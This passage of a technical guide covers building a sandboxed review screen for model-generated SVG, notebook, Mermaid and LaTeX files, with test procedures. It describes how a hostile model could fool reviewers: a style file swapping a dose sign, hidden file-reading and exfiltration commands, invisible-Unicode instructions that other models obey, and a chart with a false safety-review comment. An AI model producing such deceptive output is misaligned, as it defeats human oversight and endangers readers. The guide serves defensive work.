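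Some papers will fail to compile under these rules because they need LuaTeX or a helper program. If reviewers often need either one, the builder can allow it on the disposable machine, since the machine contains nothing worth stealing. But a malicious document can then attack the machine itself more easily, so the builder depends more on the machine's isolation.

### A paper about drug doses on the review screen

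Suppose a model delivers a twelve-page paper on safe drug doses, with a style file and a bibliography. The paper has four hidden features:

- a line in the style file that makes the command for "at most" (≤) print the sign for "at least" (≥)
- a command in the bibliography that reads a configuration file and hides its contents in the PDF
- a reference with a link whose address contains part of a confidential document
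- a figure that never finishes drawing

| Feature | Source only | Formulas drawn with KaTeX | Compiled, shown as pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sign | Visible to a reviewer who reads the style file | Shows "at most" | Shows "at least" |
| Hidden file contents | The command is visible but does nothing | The command is visible but does nothing | The machine has no confidential file to read |
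| Link | The address is visible and can't open | The address is visible and can't open | The link can't open, but its address may not appear on the page |
| Endless figure | Does nothing | Does nothing | Stops at the time limit, and the review fails |

The changed sign is the most dangerous feature for a reader, and it doesn't appear in the viewer. The viewer passes KaTeX each formula without the style file, so KaTeX displays the command's standard symbol. A reviewer approves a dose of at most 5 milligrams, but the printed paper gives the dose as at least 5. The viewer should therefore list every definition in the paper and its style files beside the formulas, and warn that the printed version may differ. If a paper redefines standard symbols, only compiling it shows what readers will see.

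Images of the compiled pages would not show the link's address or the bibliography command, so the reviewer of this paper needs to see the complete source beside them. The reviewer can reasonably reject the paper for containing a file-reading command that a paper about doses does not need.

Approving the pictures also doesn't guarantee that the next run will produce the same result. A TeX document can check the date or whether a certain file exists, and print something different depending on the result. If an editor later compiles the approved source on a journal's ordinary server, the bibliography command will find a real configuration file there, so the source needs the same isolation wherever anyone compiles it.

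## Showing source text and pictures instead of live documents

A viewer can show the source of an SVG, notebook, Mermaid or LaTeX file as plain text, or a separate machine can render the file and send back a picture. Either way, the browser has no markup to act on. Both methods are safer than sanitising the file, but each hides something from the reviewer.

### Keeping text as text

In the browser, the simplest method is to create a `pre` element and assign the source to its `textContent`. The browser then stores the characters as text without parsing them as HTML. A server that builds the page has to escape the source, replacing `&` first and then `<`, `>` and both kinds of quotation mark. If it replaces `&` last, it also changes the ampersands in the escape codes it has just written, and the reviewer sees those codes instead of the characters.

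Nothing should convert the text after that. A Markdown converter would bring back pictures and links, and a function that makes web addresses clickable would bring back links. Syntax highlighters, which colour the words in code, usually return HTML, so they add another renderer that can have flaws. If reviewers insist on colours, the highlighter should run in a sandboxed frame.

### Why a code fence does not contain anything

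A viewer that already renders Markdown can easily show the source by putting it in a code fence, but the source can close the fence early. The fence is a line of three backticks above the source and another below, and the converter displays everything between them as code. In CommonMark, the main Markdown specification, a line of backticks closes a code block if it is at least as long as the opening line and has nothing else on it. If the model's file contains such a line, the converter treats the rest of the file as ordinary Markdown, and displaying a picture in that part sends an outbound request.

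Language models also break fences by accident. *LatentMD* (Lee and Kang, 2026) presents a test of 4,179 prompts, most of which ask for a document containing code examples. Some prompts require the model to wrap its whole answer in a fence, some forbid this, and others leave it open. The prompts also vary in the number of code blocks they require. A program checks the content and the fences separately. In the main part of the test, 38.0% of the answers from nine models passed the content checks but had faulty fences.

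The researchers ran these answers through four Markdown renderers to see what a reader would get. The page came out visibly wrong in about 94% of cases where an inner fence closed the outer one too early or was as long as the outer one. For fences that never closed, the figure was 67%, which the researchers treat as a lower bound. The four renderers differed by at most 0.2 percentage points, so choosing a more forgiving one doesn't help. Of the answers with no flagged error, 12% still came out wrong, and all of these showed fences inside other fences.

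The 38% is a poor guide to everyday use because many of the prompts were meant to provoke the fault. On 248 requests from real conversation logs, 16 models broke the fences in about 2% of all their answers and in 17.5% of the answers they had wrapped in a fence. In one of these cases, a user asked for a slide presentation as a Markdown file. Claude Opus 4.5 fenced the whole file, and a code example inside it closed the fence. The remaining slides were rendered as headings and lists, and the page still looked like a plausible presentation. A program that extracted the first code block got about half of the slides.

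A hostile model can do all this on purpose. The viewer can prevent it by finding the longest run of backticks in the content and using a longer one for its own fence. It should not leave this to the model, because when Lee and Kang told models to use at least four backticks for the outer fence, the failure rate fell only from 96% to 65%. With `textContent`, the viewer doesn't have to count backticks, so there is little reason to use a fence.

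### What plain text can still do

Some reviewers read a model's output in a terminal, the text window in which people type commands, or in a log later opened in one. Terminals treat certain sequences of characters as instructions, for example to change the colour, instead of displaying them. According to MITRE, an attacker can use these sequences to move the cursor, clear the screen, fake a prompt and, on some terminals, run code. Embrace The Red's *Terminal DiLLMa* describes how language models can write these sequences.

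Tools for inspecting hostile material have had this fault too. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2506* (2026) reports that GuardDog, which scans software packages for malicious code, printed file names and code from those packages without escaping them, so a malicious package could control the terminal of the analyst investigating it. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* describes a similar flaw in the command-line tool for Mattermost, a team chat program, where a user's message could take over an administrator's clipboard.

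The remedy is to replace every control character except tabs and line breaks with a visible symbol before the text reaches a terminal or a log. A lone carriage return also needs replacing, because it sends the cursor back to the start of the line, where later text overwrites what was there. Dangerzone, a document converter for journalists, does this kind of replacement. Dangerzone's *April is the cruelest month* (2026) describes a test on a file that begins with the control characters of a newly published attack on the terminal program iTerm2. The terminal showed only harmless symbols.

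Web pages ignore terminal sequences, but Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, also has control characters. Some of them change the direction of writing so that Arabic or Hebrew can appear in an English sentence. Boucher and Anderson showed in *Trojan Source*, first published in 2021, that these characters can make the code a person sees differ from the code a compiler reads. For example, a safety check can look like working code when it is part of a comment, which the compiler skips. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) notes that most compilers accept such characters inside comments and strings, and that a person who approves a command with administrator rights may be approving a different command from the one shown.

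The later paper *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) lists other tricks: invisible characters, backspaces that delete earlier text from view, and letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file, and found 130 that left no visible trace. It adds that the same character may show up in another program, so a clean view in one editor is weak evidence that the text has no hidden characters.

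Hidden text can also do harm after approval if another model reads the file. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) gave five models instructions in invisible Unicode characters and collected 8,308 outputs. The models followed the instructions far more often when they could use tools.

*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends displaying invisible characters as visible codes, and comparing the raw text with a cleaned copy to find what the cleaning removed. On a review screen, the viewer can replace each invisible character with a coloured label such as `U+202E`. This also stops control characters from reordering the text, because they are no longer in the displayed version. Persian spelling needs one of these invisible characters and many emoji need another, so in ordinary prose the viewer should label them and let the reviewer decide. If they appear in code or commands, the viewer can refuse the file.

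Lookalike letters need a different check because they are ordinary visible characters. The viewer can mark any word that mixes alphabets, using the Unicode Consortium's list of easily confused characters. This misses words written entirely in lookalikes, so for code it is better to mark every letter outside the alphabet the reviewer expects.

Plain spaces can hide text too. If a line contains 5,000 spaces followed by an instruction, the reviewer has to scroll far to the right to see it. The viewer should wrap lines at the edge of the window, keep the file's line numbers, and replace long runs of spaces or empty lines with a label that gives their length. A line of several megabytes can freeze the browser, so the viewer should also limit how much it shows at a time, say to 10,000 characters. It should show how much remains and disable the approve button until the reviewer has opened the rest.

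### From a document to pixels

Source text is a poor way to judge a drawing, so many reviews also need a picture. Qubes OS, an operating system that keeps different activities in separate virtual machines, has had a converter for this since 2013. Its developers' blog, The Invisible Things (2013), explains that the attack usually happens when a program parses the file. Parsing the file in a disposable virtual machine protects everything outside it, but if that machine returns a converted PDF, a document that has taken over the machine can make that PDF hostile too.

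The developers therefore accept only a format so simple that the receiver can check all of it:

1. The user's machine starts a disposable virtual machine and sends it the PDF.
2. The disposable machine draws each page and converts the drawing to raw RGB, a plain list of red, green and blue values for every pixel.
3. It returns the width and height of the page, and then the list.
4. The user's machine checks the two numbers and makes sure that the amount of data matches them exactly.
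5. It builds a new PDF from the pixels.

Bad data in step 5 can at worst produce a page of static, because the script tells ImageMagick, the program that builds the new PDF, to treat whatever it receives as raw RGB pixels. ImageMagick normally guesses a file's format from its content. Without that instruction, it might parse a PDF that the disposable machine sent in place of the pixels, and the conversion would give no protection.

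A review screen can be stricter and fix the size of the picture in advance. At 1,600 by 1,200 pixels, with one byte for each of the three colours, every page has the same length:

1,600 × 1,200 × 3 = 5,760,000 bytes

The receiver rejects anything longer or shorter, and the converter no longer needs to send the width and height. Longer documents arrive as several pages of this size, up to a maximum number. The receiver encodes each page as a PNG itself. If the converter sent the PNG, the reviewer's browser would have to decompress data that a hostile document might have produced, and image decoders have flaws too.

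When a document is converted to pixels, the reviewer can't search the text, copy it or fill in a form. Conversion also makes files larger. In an example from *How Qubes makes handling PDFs way safer*, a PDF grew from 624 kilobytes to 2.3 megabytes.

### How Dangerzone does it

Dangerzone applies the Qubes idea on Windows, macOS and Linux, using containers as sandboxes. Micah Lee, a journalist and software developer, created it, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation joined him in developing it in 2022.

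The application starts a container and passes the document in, never opening it itself. Inside the container, the converter turns the document into a PDF if needed, using the office program LibreOffice for some formats, and then turns the PDF into pixels. The application receives the pixels and, according to Dangerzone's current documentation, rebuilds the PDF outside the sandbox.

*Safe Ride into the Dangerzone* (Métaireau, Pyrgiotis and Perot, 2024) explains that Dangerzone is designed on the assumption that attackers will find a flaw in its converter and take control of it. The converter runs in a container that has no network access or special rights and can't change its own file system. Since version 0.7.0, the container has also run inside gVisor, a program that stands in for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. An attacker who controls the converter must break out of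 gVisor to reach the real kernel.

That extra layer proved useful in April 2026, when researchers disclosed a flaw that let any user take full control of most Linux systems. Dangerzone's developers ran the published attack inside their sandbox, and it failed because gVisor doesn't include the faulty part of the kernel. This was the developers' own test, but it shows a general advantage of gVisor, since a document can't attack a kernel feature that gVisor lacks.

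Include Security also spent 12 days in December 2023 on an independent audit of Dangerzone. Its *Security Assessment of Dangerzone's Web and Client Applications* (2024) lists ten findings, three of low risk and seven for information only. One low-risk finding concerned the project's website. Another was that LibreOffice left features available that Dangerzone didn't need, including macros, which are small programs inside office documents. The auditors wrote that the developers confirmed the protective settings were off, but Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Dangerzone receives favorable audit* says that Dangerzone already opened documents with macros disabled. Either way, a macro could have run only inside the container.

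The audit is good evidence for the basic design, but it was done before Dangerzone adopted gVisor and doesn't cover the current version. Dangerzone also can't handle everything a review screen needs to show, because it converts office files, PDFs and SVG images but not notebooks, Mermaid diagrams or LaTeX. For those, a builder has to run the right renderer in a similar sandbox and apply the same rule about what the sandbox may return.

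### If the converter is taken over

Suppose a hostile SVG exploits a flaw in the converter and gains complete control of the machine running it. That machine has no network access, no passwords and no other documents, and it is about to be deleted. It can send only 5,760,000 bytes, which the receiver will treat as colours whatever they contain.

This works only if the converter returns nothing but the picture. Builders like to return a log too, and NVD's *CVE-2023-39342* shows the risk. Before version 0.4.2, Dangerzone's command-line tool printed the container's messages in the user's terminal, so an attacker who controlled the converter could fake messages there. Any log that a review screen accepts, including TeX's, needs the same cleaning as other untrusted text. So does any text that a character-recognition program reads from the picture to make pages searchable.

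The machine must also handle only one document. In the comments on the Qubes post, a reader suggested a central server that cleans everybody's PDFs. The post's author replied that an attacker who took over such a server could steal every later document and send harmful files to its users. On a review screen, a compromised converter that is reused for the next document could also change the next model's chart.

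A hostile converter can still show a false picture. It can draw a clean diagram where the file contains something else, paint a notice that all checks have passed, or draw a QR code, hoping the reviewer will scan it with an unrestricted phone. As with a sandboxed frame, the viewer's own notices belong outside the picture's border. The system can catch a false drawing by having two different programs draw the file on separate machines and comparing the results. An attacker would then need a flaw in both programs. The comparison has to allow for normal small differences in fonts and edges, and a careful attacker might hide a changed digit among them.

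### A browser or a static renderer

The disposable machine needs a rendering program. For SVG, this can be a full browser running without a window or a static renderer such as resvg, an open-source program that only draws SVG.

| | Full browser | resvg |
|---|---|---|
| What it draws | Web pages, SVG and anything that needs JavaScript | SVG only |
| Scripts in the file | Can run, unless the builder switches JavaScript off | Never run, because it has no JavaScript engine |
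| HTML inside `foreignObject` | Appears | Doesn't appear |
| Animation | Appears as it looked at one moment | Ignored |
| Pictures outside the file | The browser requests them, and the request fails without a network | It can read local picture files, so the disk should hold none |
| Code | Enormous, mostly in C++ | Much smaller, mostly in Rust, which prevents many memory errors |

For finished SVG files, resvg is a better default than a browser because it has a much smaller attack surface. Mermaid still needs a browser to measure text and lay out the boxes. resvg can then draw the SVG that the browser produces, but only if HTML labels are turned off, because otherwise the boxes come out empty.

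If resvg and a browser draw the same file differently, a hostile author can write an SVG that looks harmless to a reviewer in resvg but shows something else to customers who open it in Chrome. For anything that will be published, it is safest to publish the picture the reviewer saw. If the SVG itself must be published, a browser should draw the picture used for the review.

resvg should run on a disposable machine even though it is written in Rust, a safe language. A reader commenting on the Qubes post argued roughly that using a safe language would make disposable machines unnecessary for PDFs, and the author answered that the absolute safety of such languages is a myth. Rust removes many of the errors that let a file take over a program, but it doesn't stop a file from using up the memory or reading a picture from the disk.

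Browsers have an internal sandbox, but people often switch it off because it won't start inside a container. That removes a layer of protection where the files are most dangerous. The builder should give the container the settings the sandbox needs, or use a virtual machine.

### One chart that tells two stories

Source text includes everything in the file, such as comments, web addresses, transparent shapes and text outside the page, so the reviewer approves the file itself. But a drawing's source is mostly coordinates, and few people can tell what a chart looks like from a list of numbers. A picture shows the meaning at a glance but omits anything that isn't visible.

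This SVG file compares the test scores of two versions of a program:

```xml
<svg xmlns="http://www.w3.org/2000/svg" width="300" height="200">
  <!-- Checked by the safety team -->
  <rect x="40" y="160" width="50" height="20" fill="grey"/>
  <text x="40" y="195">Old: 40</text>
  <rect x="120" y="20" width="50" height="160" fill="green"/>
  <text x="120" y="195">New: 42</text>
  <a href="https://example.org/report">
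    <text x="200" y="100">Details</text>
  </a>
  <text x="40" y="260">New version crashed 9 times</text>
</svg>
```

| Feature | In the source | In the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Bars | Two heights, 20 and 160 | The new version's bar is eight times as tall |
| Scores | 40 and 42 | 40 and 42, in small print under the bars |
| Note about crashes | Readable | Missing, because it is 60 pixels below the bottom edge |
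| Link | The full address | Only the word "Details" |
| Comment | A claim that the safety team checked the file | Missing |

A reader who sees only the picture will think the new version is far better and never learn about the crashes. Someone who reads only the source will find the crashes but may not notice that the bars exaggerate a 5% difference, and in a real chart with 2,000 lines of source, they might miss both. Showing the picture and source side by side exposes both problems, but it can't show whether 40 and 42 are the true scores.

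A viewer should therefore show the picture and the source together, and make both from the same bytes. It can also attach a hash of those bytes to the reviewer's approval. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, so any program that later uses the file can check that it has the version the reviewer saw.

For long SVG files, the viewer's list of scripts and addresses should also include every comment and piece of text. The reviewer of this chart would see three pieces of text in the picture but four in the list. The tool that extracts the text can miss things, such as words drawn as shapes, so the full source should stay one click away.

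No published experiment appears to test whether people find more faults in source text, in a rendered view or in both together. The nearest studies test machines. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* measured how well GPT models understand code with hidden characters, and Lee and Kang mostly used programs to judge whether a page was corrupt. The argument for two views therefore rests on what each view leaves out, which is easy to check, and not on how reviewers perform. Two views take longer to read than one, and a reviewer in a hurry may look only at the picture, so the list of text, addresses and comments should come above the picture, where it is hard to skip.

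## Testing a review screen before it is used

A viewer built according to all the advice on SVG, notebooks, diagrams and LaTeX can still fail because of one wrong setting or an old library bundled inside a new one. Somebody therefore has to test the finished viewer with the browser, settings and network that reviewers will use. A review screen combines many parts of the web platform, and *WebSpec* (2022), a study that models browser security rules mathematically, notes that experts typically evaluate those parts without considering how they interact.

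### Step one: list every renderer and its version

The list should name programs rather than formats, because several programs may draw the same format. For example, beautiful-mermaid is a separate program that draws Mermaid diagrams, and it had a cross-site scripting flaw before version 0.1.3, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Beautiful-Mermaid package* (2026). A builder who follows only Mermaid's advisories could miss that flaw.

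Libraries also contain copies of other libraries. Some of Mermaid's prebuilt files include DOMPurify and KaTeX, and NewReleases' *npm mermaid 10.9.3*, a copy of the release notes, describes a version released only to update them. Updating the viewer's own DOMPurify does not update the copy inside Mermaid.

Suppliers don't always publish these versions. In *Mermaid diagrams viewer*, Chris wrote that a security team would not approve a plugin until it used Mermaid 11.10.0, because 11.9.0 had a cross-site scripting flaw. Chris asked how to find out which version the plugin contained, and the developer replied that it already used 11.10.0. The tester should treat an unknown version as a failure until the supplier answers.

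Each additional renderer adds a risk of error. Dijkstra's *Structured programming* (1969) points out that if a program has N parts and each is correct with probability p, the whole program works with a probability of at most p^N. For twelve renderers at 99% each, that limit is 0.99^12, or about 89%. The 99% is a made-up figure for illustration. Removing a renderer nobody needs usually takes less work than testing it.

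### Step two: prepare harmless test files

A test file tries to do something forbidden and leaves an obvious trace without causing damage. Each format needs at least one test for each of the six questions that applies to it:

| Question | Harmless test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does it run the author's instructions? | A script that turns a grey box red | A red box |
| Does it send an outbound request? | A picture, a font and a style sheet on a server the tester owns | An entry in that server's log |
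| Does it read files or session data? | A command that prints a file planted by the tester | The planted word on the page |
| Does it change or cover the screen? | A style rule that puts a purple outline around everything | A purple outline around the viewer's own buttons |
| Does it act on a click? | A link and a form that lead to the tester's server | A log entry after the click |
| Does it exhaust the machine? | The same drawing with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 shapes | A frozen screen, or an approve button that works before the drawing is complete |

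This SVG file covers the first two questions. The name `canary.example` stands for the tester's own domain.

```xml
<svg xmlns="http://www.w3.org/2000/svg" width="200" height="100">
  <rect id="box" width="90" height="90" fill="grey"/>
  <image href="https://svg-frame-01.canary.example/dot.png"
         x="100" width="90" height="90"/>
  <script>
    document.getElementById("box").setAttribute("fill", "red");
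  </script>
</svg>
```

The host name includes the format, the display method and the test number, so the tester can tell from the log which file sent the request. The tester should use a new host name for every run, because a browser may reuse a stored picture instead of contacting the server again.

HTML has more elements and attributes that can send requests than one person can remember, so it helps to start the test set from a public collection of them. The set should also include nested files, such as an SVG saved in a notebook.

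Each test needs a control, a case where the forbidden behavior should happen. One WebKit test checks whether an SVG in an `img` element sends requests. It first loads an ordinary image and reports a failure if it finds no record of that image loading. Without a control, a tester whose server is down would see an empty log and conclude that the viewer is safe.

### Step three: open the files and record what happens

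The tester opens every file in the viewer and records four things:

- **Web requests**, in the log of the tester's server.
- **Name lookups**, in the log of the name server for the tester's domain.
- **New processes**, with a monitoring tool on the reviewer's computer and on any machine that renders documents.
- **File reads outside the viewer**, with the same kind of tool.

Browsers constantly start processes and read files whatever document is open, so the tester should first record the browser's activity with an empty document, then compare the activity for each test file against it. The tester should keep each file open for a few minutes and scroll through it, since some content acts only after a delay or when it comes into view.

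The tester should first run the tests with the network block off, because a firewall would hide requests that the viewer should have prevented. The other layers also need separate tests. A sandboxed frame and a content security policy can each block scripts, so the box stays grey even when one of them is missing. Web Platform Tests' *svg-policy-with-resource* checks that an SVG in a frame follows its own policy, not the surrounding page's. If the server doesn't send the policy with framed SVG files, the viewer's own policy therefore won't cover them, however strict it is.

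The following illustrative table lists the results a tester should expect from each format's documented behaviour, not measurements of a real viewer.

| Test file | No protection (control) | Sandboxed frame with a strict policy | Picture from a disposable machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVG with the script and outside picture above | Red box, request in the log | Grey box, no request | Grey box if the renderer runs no scripts, no request |
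| Notebook with the same two features in a saved HTML output | Red box, request in the log | Grey box, no request | Grey box if the renderer runs no scripts, no request |
| Mermaid diagram with an outside picture | Request in the log | No request | No request |
| LaTeX paper that prints a planted file | An ordinary compiler prints the planted word | KaTeX draws the formulas and the word doesn't appear | The file isn't on the machine, so the word doesn't appear |

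If a control cell shows no red box, request or planted word, the test is broken and the rest of its row proves nothing.

### Step four: repeat the test for what reviewers do

Reviewers do more than look at a document, and some of their actions take it out of the viewer's protection. The tester should repeat the recording for each of these:

- **Copying.** The clipboard can hold a formatted version beside the plain text. The tester pastes it into an email program and a text editor, either of which may fetch the picture that the viewer blocked.
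- **Opening in a new tab.** The restrictions of the `img` element end here, so the result depends on the address and headers with which the server sends the file.
- **Downloading.** The tester double-clicks the saved file, as a reviewer would. An SVG will probably open in the browser, and a notebook may open in a live Jupyter interface.
- **Printing.** Style sheets can have separate rules for paper, so a document can print a different figure from the one on screen. One test file should load a picture only when somebody prints it.
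- **Clicking.** This includes the middle mouse button and the keyboard, because pressing Enter can follow a link too.

If an action fails testing, the builder should make it safe or, if that isn't possible, leave it out of the viewer. For example, a download button could save the source with a `.txt` ending.

### Step five: decide in advance what counts as failure

If a test leaves even one unexplained trace, the viewer shows that format as source text until the builder fixes the fault and the format passes every test again. This applies wherever the same renderer handles the format, so if inline SVG fails, the viewer also shows SVG outputs in notebooks as source text.

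The team should agree on the rule before the first test. Afterwards, there may be a deadline, and someone may dismiss a failure as harmless because the test script only turned a box red. The builder also needs to provide a switch for each format that can be used without releasing a new version of the viewer. The tester should test both the switches and the source view, which is the fallback when the other views fail.

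### What published tests cover

Browser makers and standards developers maintain Web Platform Tests, a shared collection that checks whether browsers follow web standards. Sender (2024), in *WPT*, counted more than 56,000 tests. Chenney wrote two of them, which check that an SVG file in an `img` element runs no script and loads nothing from outside. According to Mozilla's *Sync PR 47474*, Chrome and Safari passed both when Mozilla added them to its code for Firefox 131, but Firefox failed one. That test compares pictures, so failing it doesn't prove a leak, but it is a good reason to repeat the test with a server log.

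Cobos Álvarez's *SVG as image loading external resource from an inline sheet* tests requests that come from a style sheet inside the SVG. WebKit also has a test for audio and video. In another WebKit test, a portrait of Abraham Lincoln should appear when the page loads an SVG through `object`, but not when it loads the same file through `img`. This test is a useful model for a builder's own tests because the `object` case serves as a control.

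All these tests examine the browser. They can show that it enforces the `img` rule, but not that the viewer actually uses `img`.

Tests for sanitisers, such as DOMPurify's automated tests and Klein and Johns's program, show what gets through. They don't cover the viewer's own allow-list or the place where the viewer inserts the sanitised output.

OWASP gives seven recommendations for handling model output, including encoding it for the place where it will appear, setting a strict content security policy and logging unusual output. For details, the entry refers to OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard. It works as a checklist but has no test files for a viewer.

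### How much a pass proves

Suppose a tester picks 300 documents at random from a model's recent work, and none causes a failure. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) gave surgeons a rule for such results. If something has not happened in n cases, and n is over 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.

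The rule follows from a short calculation. If each document fails with probability p, all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p at which this probability is only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If 300 test documents produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1%. A team that reviews 10,000 documents a year could still expect up to 100 failures. It would need 30,000 tests without a failure to lower the limit to 1 in 10,000.

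O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, adds that the cases must be independent and have a constant probability. That is a fair assumption for accidental failures, such as a model occasionally writing a broken table, as long as the model and its tasks stay the same. It doesn't hold for a hostile author, who chooses the document. If one file in a billion gets a script past the viewer, a test of 300 random files will almost certainly miss it, but an author who knows how to write that file can succeed every time.

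Dijkstra wrote that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, makes the same point about security and adds that no observation can refute a claim that a protection is necessary. A builder therefore shouldn't remove the sandbox just because the test files pass without it.

Some small parts of the viewer can be tested completely, such as a table that assigns renderers to eight file types. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on Dijkstra's remark, notes that if a function has a finite set of inputs, someone can test them all. There are too many possible documents to test, however, so a viewer that passes every test still needs a network block and disposable machines.

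### A viewer that stays on Mermaid 11.14.0

Tests also go out of date. Suppose a viewer draws diagrams with Mermaid 11.14.0, released around 1 April 2026, and inserts the SVG into its own page. The viewer passes every test, and the builder pins the Mermaid version, so the viewer keeps using that version until somebody changes it.

| Date in 2026 | What becomes public | What it means for the viewer |
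|---|---|---|
| 1 April | Mermaid 11.14.0 | It passes and goes into use |
| 11 May | Advisories for flaws that 11.15.0 fixes | It fails the new tests, and diagrams fall back to source |
| 29 May | One of the May flaws appears in NVD | A team that follows only NVD first hears of this flaw |
| 6 August | Four more flaws, which 11.16.1 fixes | It fails again, as would a viewer upgraded to 11.15.0 |

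Eight ways for a diagram to cause harm became public between April and August, although the viewer did not change. Three of the May flaws affected the surrounding page, and NewReleases' *npm mermaid 10.9.6* lists a fourth, an endless loop in Gantt charts that exclude every date. OSV shows that NVD published one of them after an 18-day delay, so a builder should follow a project's own advisories.

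Upgrading Mermaid in May would have left at least one of the August flaws unfixed. According to OSV's *Mermaid XY Charts are vulnerable to an infinite loop DoS* (2026), that flaw had been there since version 10.6.0. Yet between the two sets of advisories, Snyk's *mermaid* page reported "No known security issues". Teams still using version 10 need 10.9.8, because 10.9.6 fixed the May flaws but not this one.

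Another August flaw shows why the test has to cover the finished viewer. According to Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-50159*, a diagram's style rules could affect elements next to it on the page. Most websites were safe because Mermaid normally puts its drawing alone inside a parent element, but a viewer that inserted the SVG next to its approve button was vulnerable.

That advisory comes with a short test, which the builder can add to the set. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as scientific theories do. Each advisory relevant to a review screen supplies a counterexample, which should become a permanent test file. Old files remain useful because faults return. For example, Chromium's *Add tests of SVG resource references to html files* adds tests after a Chrome update broke something in that area. Browsers update often, so the full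 set should run automatically every night and after every upgrade or change of settings.

An upgrade can also bring new code to test. NewReleases' *github mermaid-js/mermaid mermaid@11.14.0* lists two new types of diagram and a change to how Mermaid escapes characters when HTML labels are off. If a viewer allows only flowcharts and sequence diagrams, testers can skip the new types but still need to test the change to labels.

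Some advisories turn out not to matter. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-71438* describes a fifth August flaw, which an attacker can exploit only if the application passes untrusted data to certain configuration functions. Settings inside a diagram can't trigger it. Debian lists its package of Mermaid 9.2.2 as vulnerable to the prototype pollution flaw, although that flaw first appeared in 11.5.0, and notes that the listing still needs to be checked. The builder may need only an hour to rule out an advisory like these, but the viewer should show Mermaid diagrams as source until then.
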